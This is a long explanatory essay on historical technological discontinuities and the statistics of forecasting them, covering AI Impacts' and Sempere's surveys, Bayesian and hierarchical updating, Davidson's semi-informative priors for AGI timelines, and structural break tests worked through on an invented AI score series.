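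The gun was still a poor weapon. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and gunners could aim only at targets as big as a city. Grace suggests that the army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians, and that engineers might have been able to build such a gun long before anyone had a reason to. If so, the jump reflects a change in what people wanted more than an advance in technology.

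The intercontinental missile was a much more important jump, and a more predictable one. The first to be tested successfully, the Soviet R-7 in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts was unsure how fast the R-7 flew, but this hardly affected its finding that the missile was at least a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend. A missile would have to fly at under 2,314 knots to fall short of that mark, and at that speed it could not cross the ocean.

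A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Rockets could therefore improve gradually for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, and the first one with enough range was bound to beat the record by a huge margin. Aeroplanes had caused a similar jump in 1919. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, and if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. By the time an aeroplane had the range, it was four times as fast as the best ship and 351 years ahead of trend.

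Grace notes that a forecaster could have predicted the missile by following the speed of rockets instead of the speed of transatlantic transport. This works only if the forecaster knows which threshold matters and which technology is approaching it, but then the narrow trend gives years of warning of a jump in the broad one. The missile is therefore a counterexample to the general advice to rely on broad measures because they are smoother.

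Soldiers load a breech-loading rifle from the rear, which is quicker than pushing the bullet down the barrel and can be done lying down. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) reports that one of the first such rifles in British service, introduced in 1777, could fire about six shots a minute. Well-trained soldiers could already fire four with a musket, and some expensive, fragile revolvers predated the rifle. The Prussian rifle of 1841, which brought breech loading into general use, also managed about six. The researchers had too little data to draw a trend, and they did not try to measure the rifles' effect on an army's fighting strength, which was the reason people had suggested studying them.

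Four kinds of weapon can't give a base rate for weapons, because people suggested them for seeming abrupt. They do show that how many years a weapon was ahead of trend is a poor guide to its military importance. The Paris Gun was 227 years ahead, while nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead relative to weight but not ahead at all relative to cost.

### How the trend line and the data affect the count

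The choice of curve made no difference to whether there was a jump in the nuclear case, but it often does in closer cases. Human altitude records, which AI Impacts studied later, are an extreme example. When Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961, he was 23 years ahead of the trend for rocket aircraft. The newest of those aircraft, the X-15, had been improving faster than the earlier ones, however. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) explains that a forecaster who had given the X-15's two records a lot of weight would have found Gagarin's flight only 5 years ahead of the trend.

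In 1968, Apollo 8 carried its crew to the Moon, about 276 times as far from Earth as anyone had travelled before, yet the researchers measured a discontinuity of just 5 years. The three previous records, from 1964 to 1966, had been rising so steeply that extending their trend would have predicted a similar distance by about 1973. Adding Gagarin's flight makes the trend much flatter and puts Apollo 8 ahead by 19 years, which is a moderate discontinuity. The researchers decided that this discontinuity was not robust.

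Land speed records raise the same problem. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more when it compared each record with the average progress since records began. When it divided the history into several shorter trends, it found four discontinuities of between 12 and 25 years. Both results come from the same data, in which the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 afterward.

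*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) argues that when a technology is improving quickly, missing data points between two records can make steady progress look like a jump. It concludes that nobody had yet demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. AI Impacts finished its survey later, but it used judgement rather than a formal test to decide which discontinuities were robust, so the criticism still partly applies.

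The researchers could sometimes identify a jump despite gaps in the records. They had balloon altitude records of 4,000 metres in 1784 and 7,280 metres in 1803, with nothing in between, and the second was 1,693 years ahead of trend. Even if balloonists had climbed a little higher every year, each year would have added about 85 extra years of progress at the earlier rate, and at least one probably added more than a hundred. The missing records hardly matter for a jump that large, though they would matter a great deal for one of 10 or 20 years.

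### Sempere's fifty technologies

A sample of technologies that weren't chosen for their jumps would give a better base rate. Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including those in aviation, printing, radar, transistors and nuclear weapons. The 18 that probably had none included telephones, photography, hearing aids and roller coasters.

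Twelve out of 50 is 24 per cent. Sempere then assumed that about a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust discontinuity if properly investigated, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent. He treated 8 to 24 per cent as a range. The list is closer to a random sample than AI Impacts' suggestions, but the verdicts are less reliable because he did not require a measured trend. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities had led him to see too many.

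The yearly rate depends on the starting date. Counted from the first mention of each technology, big discontinuities took an average of 1,055 years to arrive, a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, which is also what AI Impacts found. But people had been imagining flight and working metal for thousands of years, and only one of the 12 discontinuities, printing, happened before 1850. When Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later, the average wait fell to 88 years, or about 1 per cent a year.

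That 1 per cent applies only to technologies that do jump. Sempere gave a technology about which nothing else is known a roughly 10 per cent chance of ever having a large, robust discontinuity, which makes the yearly chance about 0.1 per cent. For AI, he raised the 10 per cent to 30 per cent, and the 1 per cent to 2 per cent a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He said he had no principled method for these adjustments.

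A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two surveys measured different stages of the same process. AI Impacts had started with suggestions, discarded the weak ones, collected data on the rest, and then identified the large and robust discontinuities. Its 32 per cent was the success rate of candidates that already looked strong, while Sempere had estimated how many technologies would look strong. On this account, the combined rate is 24 per cent of 32 per cent, or about 8 per cent, which is close to Sempere's lower figure.

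AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had marked as plausibly big, and had found large, robust discontinuities in three. Three out of seven is somewhat higher than 32 per cent and would raise the combined estimate to about 10 per cent. Sempere noted that with only eight cases, two or three successes are almost equally likely if the true rate is 32 per cent, so the difference is weak evidence of a higher rate.

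A more serious worry was that some entries on the list, such as "robotics", cover far more technologies than others, such as "condoms". A broad field has more chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology could be well below 8 per cent. Sempere went back to his data and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of the broad entries and 24 per cent of the narrow ones. This suggests that breadth matters less than one would expect, though with so few cases in each group, the equal rates could easily be due to chance.

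AI is one of the broad entries. It includes chess programs, image recognition, language models and much else, so the AI Impacts researcher thought it might be right to use the higher rate for AI. But a jump somewhere in a broad field may be harmless. To the researcher, a sudden improvement in predicting geopolitics seemed worrying, but one in diagnosing cancer did not.

### Surprising to whom?

One critic repeated the complaint that somebody can always find a smooth graph afterwards, and thought this research was counting the wrong thing. The critic proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. For example, European ships grew gradually over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

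Sempere replied that he had not used hindsight to explain away sudden changes. Engineers improved radar through several versions during the Second World War, each a bit less bad than the last, and he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. He added that radar had certainly affected the decisions of the German navy, whose submarines became much less effective. This is a good defence of his list, but it doesn't supply the number the critic wanted. That number would depend on the observer as well as the technology, since ships that were part of a trend to people in Lisbon were a complete surprise to people in Mexico.

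*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) covers a related problem that AI Impacts staff had discussed among themselves. It distinguishes how progress happened from how well a forecaster would have done at the time. The two questions usually have the same answer, but hindsight can make a past trend much clearer than it was. When the first aeroplane crossed the Atlantic in 1919, the improvement in steamship times could have been either linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, so ships would have needed perhaps 500 years to catch up with the aeroplane. A forecaster in 1919 who had guessed an exponential trend would have expected ships to catch up much sooner, and so would have been wrong by far fewer years.

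Sometimes people at the time knew things that the trend leaves out. The second working transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1866, was 1,335 years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method, because the first had failed after about a month and one surprise was not enough to change the assumed trend. But the first cable had worked very badly, taking 16 hours to send 98 words, and the second worked about as well as other good cables of the period. Anyone following the project would have wondered when somebody would pay for another attempt, and would hardly have been surprised by the second cable.

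In other cases, people at the time knew less. Records for bridges, buildings and weapons were set all over the world, and probably nobody could have compiled them as they happened. Governments also kept some of them secret. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that when the first nuclear weapon was tested in 1945, no single person knew the state of both the American and the German programmes.

AI Impacts focused on describing past progress, partly so that other researchers could reuse the results and partly to avoid guessing what a hypothetical forecaster in 1850 would have believed. Its 32 per cent is therefore a rate of departures from trends drawn in hindsight. The rate of real surprises may be lower for people who follow a technology closely, and is probably higher for those who learn of a new system only when its developers announce it.

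## How far one case should move a probability

A survey of past technologies gives a forecaster a starting rate for sudden jumps. When another technology then jumps, the forecaster has to decide how far to raise that rate. The answer depends partly on simple arithmetic, and partly on how sure the forecaster is of the reference class and how the new case was found.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident somebody should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, works for any yes-or-no outcome. For jumps it is

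chance that the next case is a jump = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where n is the number of cases in the class and s is the number that jumped. The formula follows from assuming at the start that every possible rate is equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with a jump and one without, so a forecaster who has seen three cases and no jumps does not conclude that jumps are impossible.

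Suppose that four technologies out of fifty have jumped, which is about the share Sempere estimated. The rule gives a 9.6 per cent chance for the next one. If that one jumps too, the estimate rises to 11.3 per cent. In a class of three technologies with no jumps, the estimate starts at 20 per cent, and one jump takes it to 33 per cent. In general,

rise after one more jump = (1 − old estimate) ÷ (n + 3)

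The 20 per cent in the small class comes mostly from the imaginary cases, and it is far too high for an event as rare as a large jump. A forecaster could instead start with a hundred imaginary cases, only one of which jumped. Adding one real jump would then raise the estimate from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent for the class of three, and from 3.3 to 4.0 per cent for the class of fifty. The estimate for the small class still nearly doubles, but both estimates remain low.

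### When one case changes the class

Laplace's rule treats every case as a draw from a single class. If a forecaster is also unsure which class a new technology belongs to, one case can move the probability much more.

Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent confident that jumps occur in 1 per cent of technologies, and gives a 10 per cent chance to the view that they occur in 20 per cent. The forecast for the next technology is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. The forecaster now picks a technology in advance, watches it, and sees it jump. By Bayes' rule,

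new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on one view ÷ chance of the evidence on the other)

The odds on the 20 per cent view were 1 to 9. A jump is twenty times as likely on that view, so seeing one raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 per cent. The forecast for the next technology rises to about 14 per cent.

This single case made the forecast almost five times as high, although the two possible rates are still 1 and 20 per cent. If the forecaster had been 99.9 per cent sure of the lower rate, the forecast would have risen only from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore both apply Bayes' rule to the same jump and draw very different conclusions, because they began with different confidence in the broad class.

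### How the forecaster found the case

Forecasters seldom pick a technology in advance and wait. More often, somebody looks back over many technologies and mentions one that jumped. The evidence is then only that at least one of them did, and

chance of at least one jump among n technologies = 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ

With fifty technologies to choose from, this chance is 39 per cent if the rate is 1 per cent, and almost 100 per cent if the rate is 20 per cent. Finding an example is only about 2.5 times as likely on the second view, so it does much less to support that view:

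| Technologies searched for an example | Belief in the 20% rate | Forecast for the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 14% |
| 10 | 51% | 11% |
| 50 | 22% | 5.2% |
| 200 | 11% | 3.2% |

Suppose the forecaster then learns that the other 49 technologies did not jump. The 20 per cent view implies that about ten of the fifty should have jumped, so the probability of that view falls to about 1 in 15,000. The forecast falls to 1.0 per cent, below the original 2.9. The same jump can therefore raise the forecast nearly fivefold if the forecaster knows only about that case, or leave it about two-thirds lower if the forecaster also knows that the other 49 did not jump.

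Once the forecaster knows all fifty outcomes, it no longer matters how they learned of the jump. This is the main advantage that a survey recording failures has over a list of precedents.

People tend to give too much weight to how striking a case is. The size of a jump favours the 20 per cent view only if large jumps would be a bigger share of all jumps under that view. People are also sure to remember the most spectacular cases. Nuclear weapons would come up in almost any argument about abrupt technologies, whether jumps were common or rare, so a forecaster learns almost nothing about how often jumps happen from hearing that example again.

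People can select mechanisms in the same way. Someone whose examples of feedback loops are explosions and epidemics will believe that feedback usually grows out of control. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate their surroundings. Test results for AI raise the same problem. If a company tries a new system on fifty tests and publicises the most impressive score, the right comparison is with the best of fifty scores, not a typical one.

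### Partial pooling

Two fixed rates are a crude way to express doubt about the reference class. If four technologies out of fifty had jumped, the two views above would be about equally likely, although the observed rate of 8 per cent fits neither well.

Statisticians can avoid this by giving each class its own rate in what they call a hierarchical model. They use all the classes together to estimate the average rate and how much the rates vary. They then move each class's estimate from its own record towards the average, and they move small classes furthest. This is partial pooling. In a simple version,

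pooled estimate = (s + m × q) ÷ (n + m)

Here q is the average rate across classes, and m is the number of imaginary cases that the average is worth. The value of m depends on how much the true rates differ between classes:

m = q × (1 − q) ÷ variance of the class rates − 1

Suppose the average rate is 4 per cent. If the standard deviation of the class rates (the square root of the variance) is 8 percentage points, m is 5. If it is 2 points, m is 95. For three of the classes, the estimates are:

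| Record of the class | Rate from its own record | Pooled, if classes differ a lot (m = 5) | Pooled, if classes are similar (m = 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 jumps in 200 cases | 8% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 jumps in 10 cases | 20% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| 1 jump in 3 cases | 33% | 15.0% | 4.9% |

A forecaster who merged all the classes would use 4 per cent for each, and one who kept them separate would use 33 per cent for the smallest. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between. Before its jump, the smallest class had two cases and no jumps. Its pooled estimate was then 2.9 per cent with m at 5, which suits classes that differ a lot, or 3.9 per cent with m at 95, which suits similar classes. The jump makes the first estimate about five times as high but raises the second by only a quarter.

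The method has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive estimates, with n ÷ (n + m) in place of the correlation. Both have the weakness that someone must supply the number that controls the correction. A statistician can estimate m well from hundreds of classes but not from four or five. The gap between product features and other measures in AI Impacts' survey suggests that classes differ, but the survey was not a random sample.

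Partial pooling also treats the classes as interchangeable until their records are taken into account. If the forecaster has a causal reason to expect more jumps in one class, they have to add it to the model. They also still have to decide where to draw the boundaries between classes.

### AlphaZero among many measures of AI

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at a very high level. Some people claimed that it was a discontinuity in how well one system could play several games, and that other AI technologies were therefore unusually likely to improve suddenly.

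AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity, but doubted that a discontinuity there would matter much. It was unclear whether anyone had cared enough about getting one system to play many games to put effort into it. Even if someone had, one jump among many areas of AI would not clearly make jumps more likely in general, and would give no reason to expect one in any other particular area.

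The earlier arithmetic mostly supports this reply. Suppose researchers examined fifty measures of AI and found a jump only in AlphaZero's. A forecaster who started at 2.9 per cent should then lower the estimate for the next measure to 1.0 per cent. But AI Impacts had not looked closely at the other areas either. If the forecaster knows only that at least one of the fifty jumped, the estimate should rise to about 5 per cent.

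The arithmetic also assumes that the measures are independent, and in AI they often aren't. Progress on many tests comes from the same methods and computers, so fifty smooth trends may amount to far fewer than fifty separate pieces of evidence. If they amount to only ten independent cases, one jump and nine smooth trends leave the forecast at 5.7 per cent, about double its starting value. Shared causes also weaken AI Impacts' claim that a jump in one place gives no reason to expect one elsewhere. If AlphaZero's jump came from a method that works on many problems, a forecaster should expect more jumps on those problems in particular.

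AI Impacts said it would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. One reason is that such a case would raise the base rate. Another is that many people expect AI to progress in jumps, and a confirmed case would be evidence that they are right, even if nobody has explained why. AI Impacts might therefore raise its estimate by more than the change in the base rate alone would justify.

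A jump supports the popular expectation of jumps only if people held that expectation beforehand and would have counted a smooth record against it. If they came to expect jumps partly because of AlphaZero, counting both AlphaZero and their opinion counts the same evidence twice.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Forecasting when AGI will arrive involves a similar choice between classes, though AGI could arrive without a jump. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how much effort researchers are putting in and that no one has built AGI yet, but nothing else about the field's progress.

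Davidson rejected Laplace's rule as a way to forecast AGI because it would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten years, or 99 per cent within ten years if each month counts as an attempt. People knew even in 1956 that ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. If each of the 64 years up to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the same rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036.

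Davidson therefore used a more general rule:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + f ÷ v)

A forecaster might start with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and then see fifty years of failure. The higher the number of what Davidson calls "virtual successes", the more firmly the forecaster holds the original estimate. The fifty failures reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 600 when that number is 0.1, to 1 in 150 when it is 1, and to 1 in 105 when it is 10. Davidson found the first change much too large and the last much too small, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

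The choice of v depends on the reference classes, much as the choice of m does in partial pooling. If AGI clearly belongs in one class whose members were about equally hard to achieve, the forecaster should use a higher v. If several widely different classes might apply, the forecaster should use a lower v, so that new evidence changes the estimate more.

The first-year chance has much more effect on the result. Davidson looked at four classes to set it:

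| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; about 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) | Most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
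| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The best data were for the conjectures, which resemble AGI least. For the most relevant class, Davidson listed 11 successful projects that took a median of 75 years. This list leaves out the fields that failed, and he tried to allow for this in the cautious estimate. For the class of transformative developments, he assumed there had been just two.

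Davidson used the class of technologies under development in 2020 mainly to check his method. He supposed that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies, and expected fewer than one of them to succeed within twenty years. If his method predicted many more successes, something would be wrong with it. He put very little weight on the exact limits this gave him, but the check is a good one because anyone who chooses weights for AI can work out what the same weights would imply for other technologies.

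Davidson chose a first-year chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central figure, which gives a 4 per cent chance by 2036. In other versions, he defined an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power instead of a year. Both were growing fast, so these versions counted more attempts by 2036 and gave higher chances. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a range from 1 to 18. This was only a starting point even in 2021, because he deliberately left out what AI systems could already do.

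Davidson also updated the weights on different versions of the model. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to versions with first-year chances of AGI of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020 the weights should be about 7, 36 and 56 per cent, because so many years without AGI were less likely under the more optimistic versions. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the forecaster leaves the weights equal.

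A forecaster who was less optimistic about AGI in 1956 can end up more optimistic by 2020. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson described a forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance to AGI being impossible and the other 80 per cent to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule makes early success so likely that the lack of AGI by 2020 should leave this forecaster more than 90 per cent sure that AGI is impossible, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is under 2 per cent. If the forecaster had instead started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance by 2036 would be 6.3 per cent.

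### Objections to the weights

Davidson says he weighted the different versions of the model by intuition. He also combined the four classes without a formula, and thought that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply. He had not worked out what these would imply, but a forecaster who gave a lot of weight to the ancient ambitions would presumably start with a much lower probability.

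Another problem is that hindsight can lead forecasters to count the same evidence twice. Davidson acknowledged in the same discussion that knowing nobody had built AGI might have led him to choose a lower first-year chance. If it did, his range is too low, because the model lowers the estimate again for the same 64 years of failure. A forecaster who chooses a reference class after hearing about a striking jump can make the opposite mistake, by choosing a class in which jumps are common and then counting the jump as further evidence for a high rate.

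A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, objected that there is no clear "first trial" of building AGI and no sensible way to give it a probability. Davidson partly answers this in his report. When v is 1, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years, so a forecaster can choose a typical waiting time and ignore the first year. He also tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. With the chance over the first hundred years held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. How the model treats the early years therefore matters less than the choice of waiting time, which still depends on the reference classes.

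In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made the broader objection that people should stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" because they had come to cover too many different things. "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, but by then people also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting ideas that sound strange, and correcting an estimate for a suspected bias. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his lists of outside and inside views.

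Kokotajlo's main worry was that these other methods gained credibility from the good reputation of reference classes. Someone who doubles an estimate because projects usually run late may be right, but the size of the adjustment is a guess unless it comes from data. He also criticised making one forecast of each kind and averaging them with intuitive weights. People often cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments in support of this practice, but Kokotajlo thought the tournaments had not shown that it works. He recommended naming the method actually used, which prompts people to ask which class the forecaster chose and why it is the best one. He accepted that Davidson's four classes were a real use of reference classes.

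Yudkowsky doubted that new words would help, since people could call their favourite comparison a reference class. Another commenter thought that most intellectuals relied too little on past cases and too much on their own models. The commenter's example was the argument that AI reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, but around 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had described it as a recent achievement. These conflicting dates are a good reason to distrust the label "insect-level", but weak evidence about what more computing power can do.

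The same commenter pointed out that the people in Tetlock's tournaments also had many reference classes and no formula for choosing among them, yet still seemed to manage. This suggests that intuitive weights can work. But tournament questions resolve within a few years, so forecasters can learn whose judgement is reliable, while nobody has a record of forecasting AGI. Davidson proposed the nearest substitute, which is to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the twentieth century, apply his method to each, and see how well its probabilities would have matched the outcomes.

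## Testing whether a trend has changed

When a score is surprisingly high, formal statistical tests can help a forecaster choose between noise, a single outlier and a new trend. Most start from a null hypothesis, a default claim such as "the old trend continues and the rest is noise". The forecaster then calculates the p-value, which is how often data at least as strange as the real data would turn up if that claim were true. By convention, people reject the claim when the p-value is below 5 per cent. Working out the probability that the old trend continues also requires a starting probability and Bayes' rule, so a p-value of 1 per cent does not mean that the old trend has a 1 per cent chance of continuing.

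The same invented series can illustrate all the tests. Suppose an AI test has produced these yearly scores:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.87 | 13.13 | 15.13 | 18.87 | 20.87 | 21.13 | 23.13 | 26.87 | 34.00 |

The straight line that best fits the first eight scores, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE), is 10 + 2 × year. Each score lies √0.75, or about 0.87, above or below this line, so the SSE is 8 × 0.75 = 6. The forecaster estimated the line's level and slope from the eight scores, which leaves 8 − 2 = 6 degrees of freedom. The residual standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the line, is √(6 ÷ 6) = 1. The line reaches 28 in year 9, so the new score is 6 units above it, or three years ahead of trend.

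### Testing one new score

The prediction test has the null hypothesis that the ninth score comes from the same line as the others, with the same amount of noise. Its formula is

t = (new score − predicted score) ÷ (s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Sxx))

Here s is the residual standard error, n is the number of earlier scores, x is the new year, x̄ is the average of the earlier years (4.5), and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average (42). Under the square root, the 1 stands for noise in the new score, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as the forecaster looks further ahead.

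This gives t = 6 ÷ 1.27, or about 4.7. With 6 degrees of freedom, noise alone would produce a gap this large in either direction about once in 310 tries, so the forecaster rejects "same trend, ordinary noise". If the forecaster had known the size of the noise exactly, the chance would have been below 1 in 400,000. It is higher here because the test allows for the roughness of a noise estimate based on only eight scores.

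The test also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Structural Breaks*, Bruce Hansen's 2012 lecture notes on forecasting, describes an alternative by Donald Andrews that does not need this assumption. The forecaster compares the errors in the latest stretch of data with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. With only nine scores this method is nearly useless, because the last score would have the largest error by chance in one series out of nine. So the figure of 1 in 310 comes mostly from assuming a bell curve. If the noise has a heavy tail, a gap of 6 may be much less unusual.

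Even a firm rejection leaves open whether the score is a single outlier or the start of a level shift or slope change. All three readings add nothing to the old line for eight years and 6 in year 9, so no calculation on these nine scores can separate them. Later scores can:

| Reading of the ninth score | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error or single outlier | 30 | 32 | 34 |
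| Level shift | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| Slope change | 42 | 50 | 58 |

If the old line still holds, the tenth score should lie between about 26.7 and 33.3 in 95 per cent of cases. A score near 36 would rule out a simple return to trend, and one near 42 would favour a slope change. But a level shift can come with a small slope change, which can take several more years to detect.

### How much one score moves the line

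Adding the ninth score and refitting the line raises the slope from 2.0 to 2.4. The simplest way to measure this influence is to leave out each score in turn and refit the line. Leaving out any score other than the ninth gives a slope between 2.37 and 2.59, so the ninth score has the most influence on the slope.

Much of this influence comes from its position at the end of the series. Scores at the ends can tilt a line more than scores in the middle, which statisticians call leverage. If the score in the middle year of nine had been 6 units too high, it would have raised the line without changing its slope. The newest score always has high leverage, which is unfortunate because the forecaster knows least about it.

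Cook's distance combines the size of the surprise with the leverage:

D = sum of squared changes in the fitted line when one score is left out ÷ (number of coefficients × s²)

The line has 2 coefficients, and s² is 4.06 for the line fitted to all nine scores. When the ninth score is left out, the squared changes in the nine fitted values add up to 13.6, so D is 13.6 ÷ (2 × 4.06), or about 1.7. Many statisticians examine any score with a distance above 1. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since Cook's distance has no null hypothesis of its own and gives no p-value.

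A large D shows that the forecast depends heavily on one score, but that score may be correct. It may even be the only one from a new trend, and leaving it out would then make the forecast worse. Leaving out one score at a time can also miss a pair of unusual scores. Suppose the tenth score is 36.5. The slope through all ten scores is 2.6, and leaving out either of the last two only lowers it to about 2.4 or 2.5. It falls back to 2.0 only if the forecaster leaves out both.

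### When the date of the change is known

Suppose the next three scores are 36.5, 37.0 and 40.5. The forecaster now has four scores after the supposed break, enough to fit a second line. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test with the null hypothesis that the same line holds before and after a known date:

F = ((SSE of one line − SSE of two lines) ÷ k) ÷ (SSE of two lines ÷ (n − 2k))

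where k is the number of coefficients in each line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and F measures whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. One line through all twelve scores has an SSE of 39.1. Two lines that meet no condition at the break have 6.0 and 1.5, or 7.5 together. With k = 2 and n = 12, F is 16.8, far above the 5 per cent cut-off of 4.5. The p-value is about 0.14 per cent.

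The second line is 16 + 2 × year, so the level has risen by 6 and the estimated slope is unchanged. However, the 95 per cent range for the change in slope runs from about −1.1 to +1.1. Four new scores are enough to show that something changed, but progress could now be anywhere from about half as fast to about 50 per cent faster than before.

Chow also proposed a version of the test for when there are too few new scores to fit a second line. With only one new score, this version is equivalent to the prediction test, and F equals t², or 22.4. Both of Chow's versions assume the noise is equally large before and after the break. Hansen recommends the Wald test, a related statistic that allows the noise to differ.

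The more serious problem is that the Chow test assumes the break date was chosen without looking at the data. A historian who tests whether a trend changed when a law came into force can meet that assumption, but the forecaster here picked year 9 because the ninth score looked strange. Almost any noisy series has some point where a break would look plausible, and searching for that point before running the test makes the p-value too small.

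### When the date is unknown

In 1993 Andrews solved this problem by making the search part of the test. The forecaster calculates the F or Wald statistic for every possible date and keeps the largest. The null hypothesis is that the trend never changed, and the cut-off is the value that the largest statistic would rarely exceed if that were true. For the invented series, with at least three scores on each side, there are seven possible dates:

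| Last year of the first line | SSE of two lines | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 20.1 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 29.9 | 1.2 |

The best date is clearly between years 8 and 9. Searching seven dates can multiply the p-value by at most seven, which still leaves it below 1 per cent. But a break between years 7 and 8, with an F of 5.3, would also have been significant in an ordinary Chow test, only because that date is close to the real break.

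Searching for the date of a change raises the cut-off considerably. When a forecaster tests one coefficient at the 1 per cent level, the Wald statistic has to exceed 6.6 if the date is known but 12.2 if it is not. For seven coefficients, the cut-offs are 18.5 and 26.7. These values assume a large sample and explanatory variables whose behaviour is stable over time. A calendar year is not stable because it always increases, so a forecaster who fits a trend line needs separate tables or a simulation.

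Hansen shows how much the large-sample assumption can matter. He searched for a break in a model of American economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and the largest test statistic was 27. The p-value from Andrews's tables was 0.8 per cent. Hansen then repeated the search on many artificial data sets without a break to see how large the largest statistic usually gets. The p-value rose to 10.6 per cent, so the apparent break was no longer significant. About 200 quarters were too few for the tables to be accurate, and most AI series are shorter.

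The estimated date of a break is also uncertain, though large breaks are easier to date. For economic growth, Hansen's best estimate was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90 per cent range from 1979 to 1982, while another gave 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate. The variance of the same model's errors had a much clearer break, falling from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, and the first method placed that date within a range of about half a year.

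The worst limitation for forecasters is that the search usually leaves out the first and last 15 per cent of the data, because a line through very few points is unreliable. On a series of forty AI models, this excludes the six newest. Andrews's test therefore works best for changes that happened some time ago, and a forecaster testing the newest model has to use the prediction test or Andrews's later test for the end of a sample.

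### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), a survey of the field, explains how it works. The forecaster divides the series into segments of some minimum length, fits each segment separately, and chooses the set of break dates with the smallest total SSE. A series of n points has at most n(n + 1) ÷ 2 possible segments, or 78 for twelve scores and 5,050 for a hundred. A computer can fit each segment once and then find the best combination, so a search for five breaks takes little longer than a search for two.

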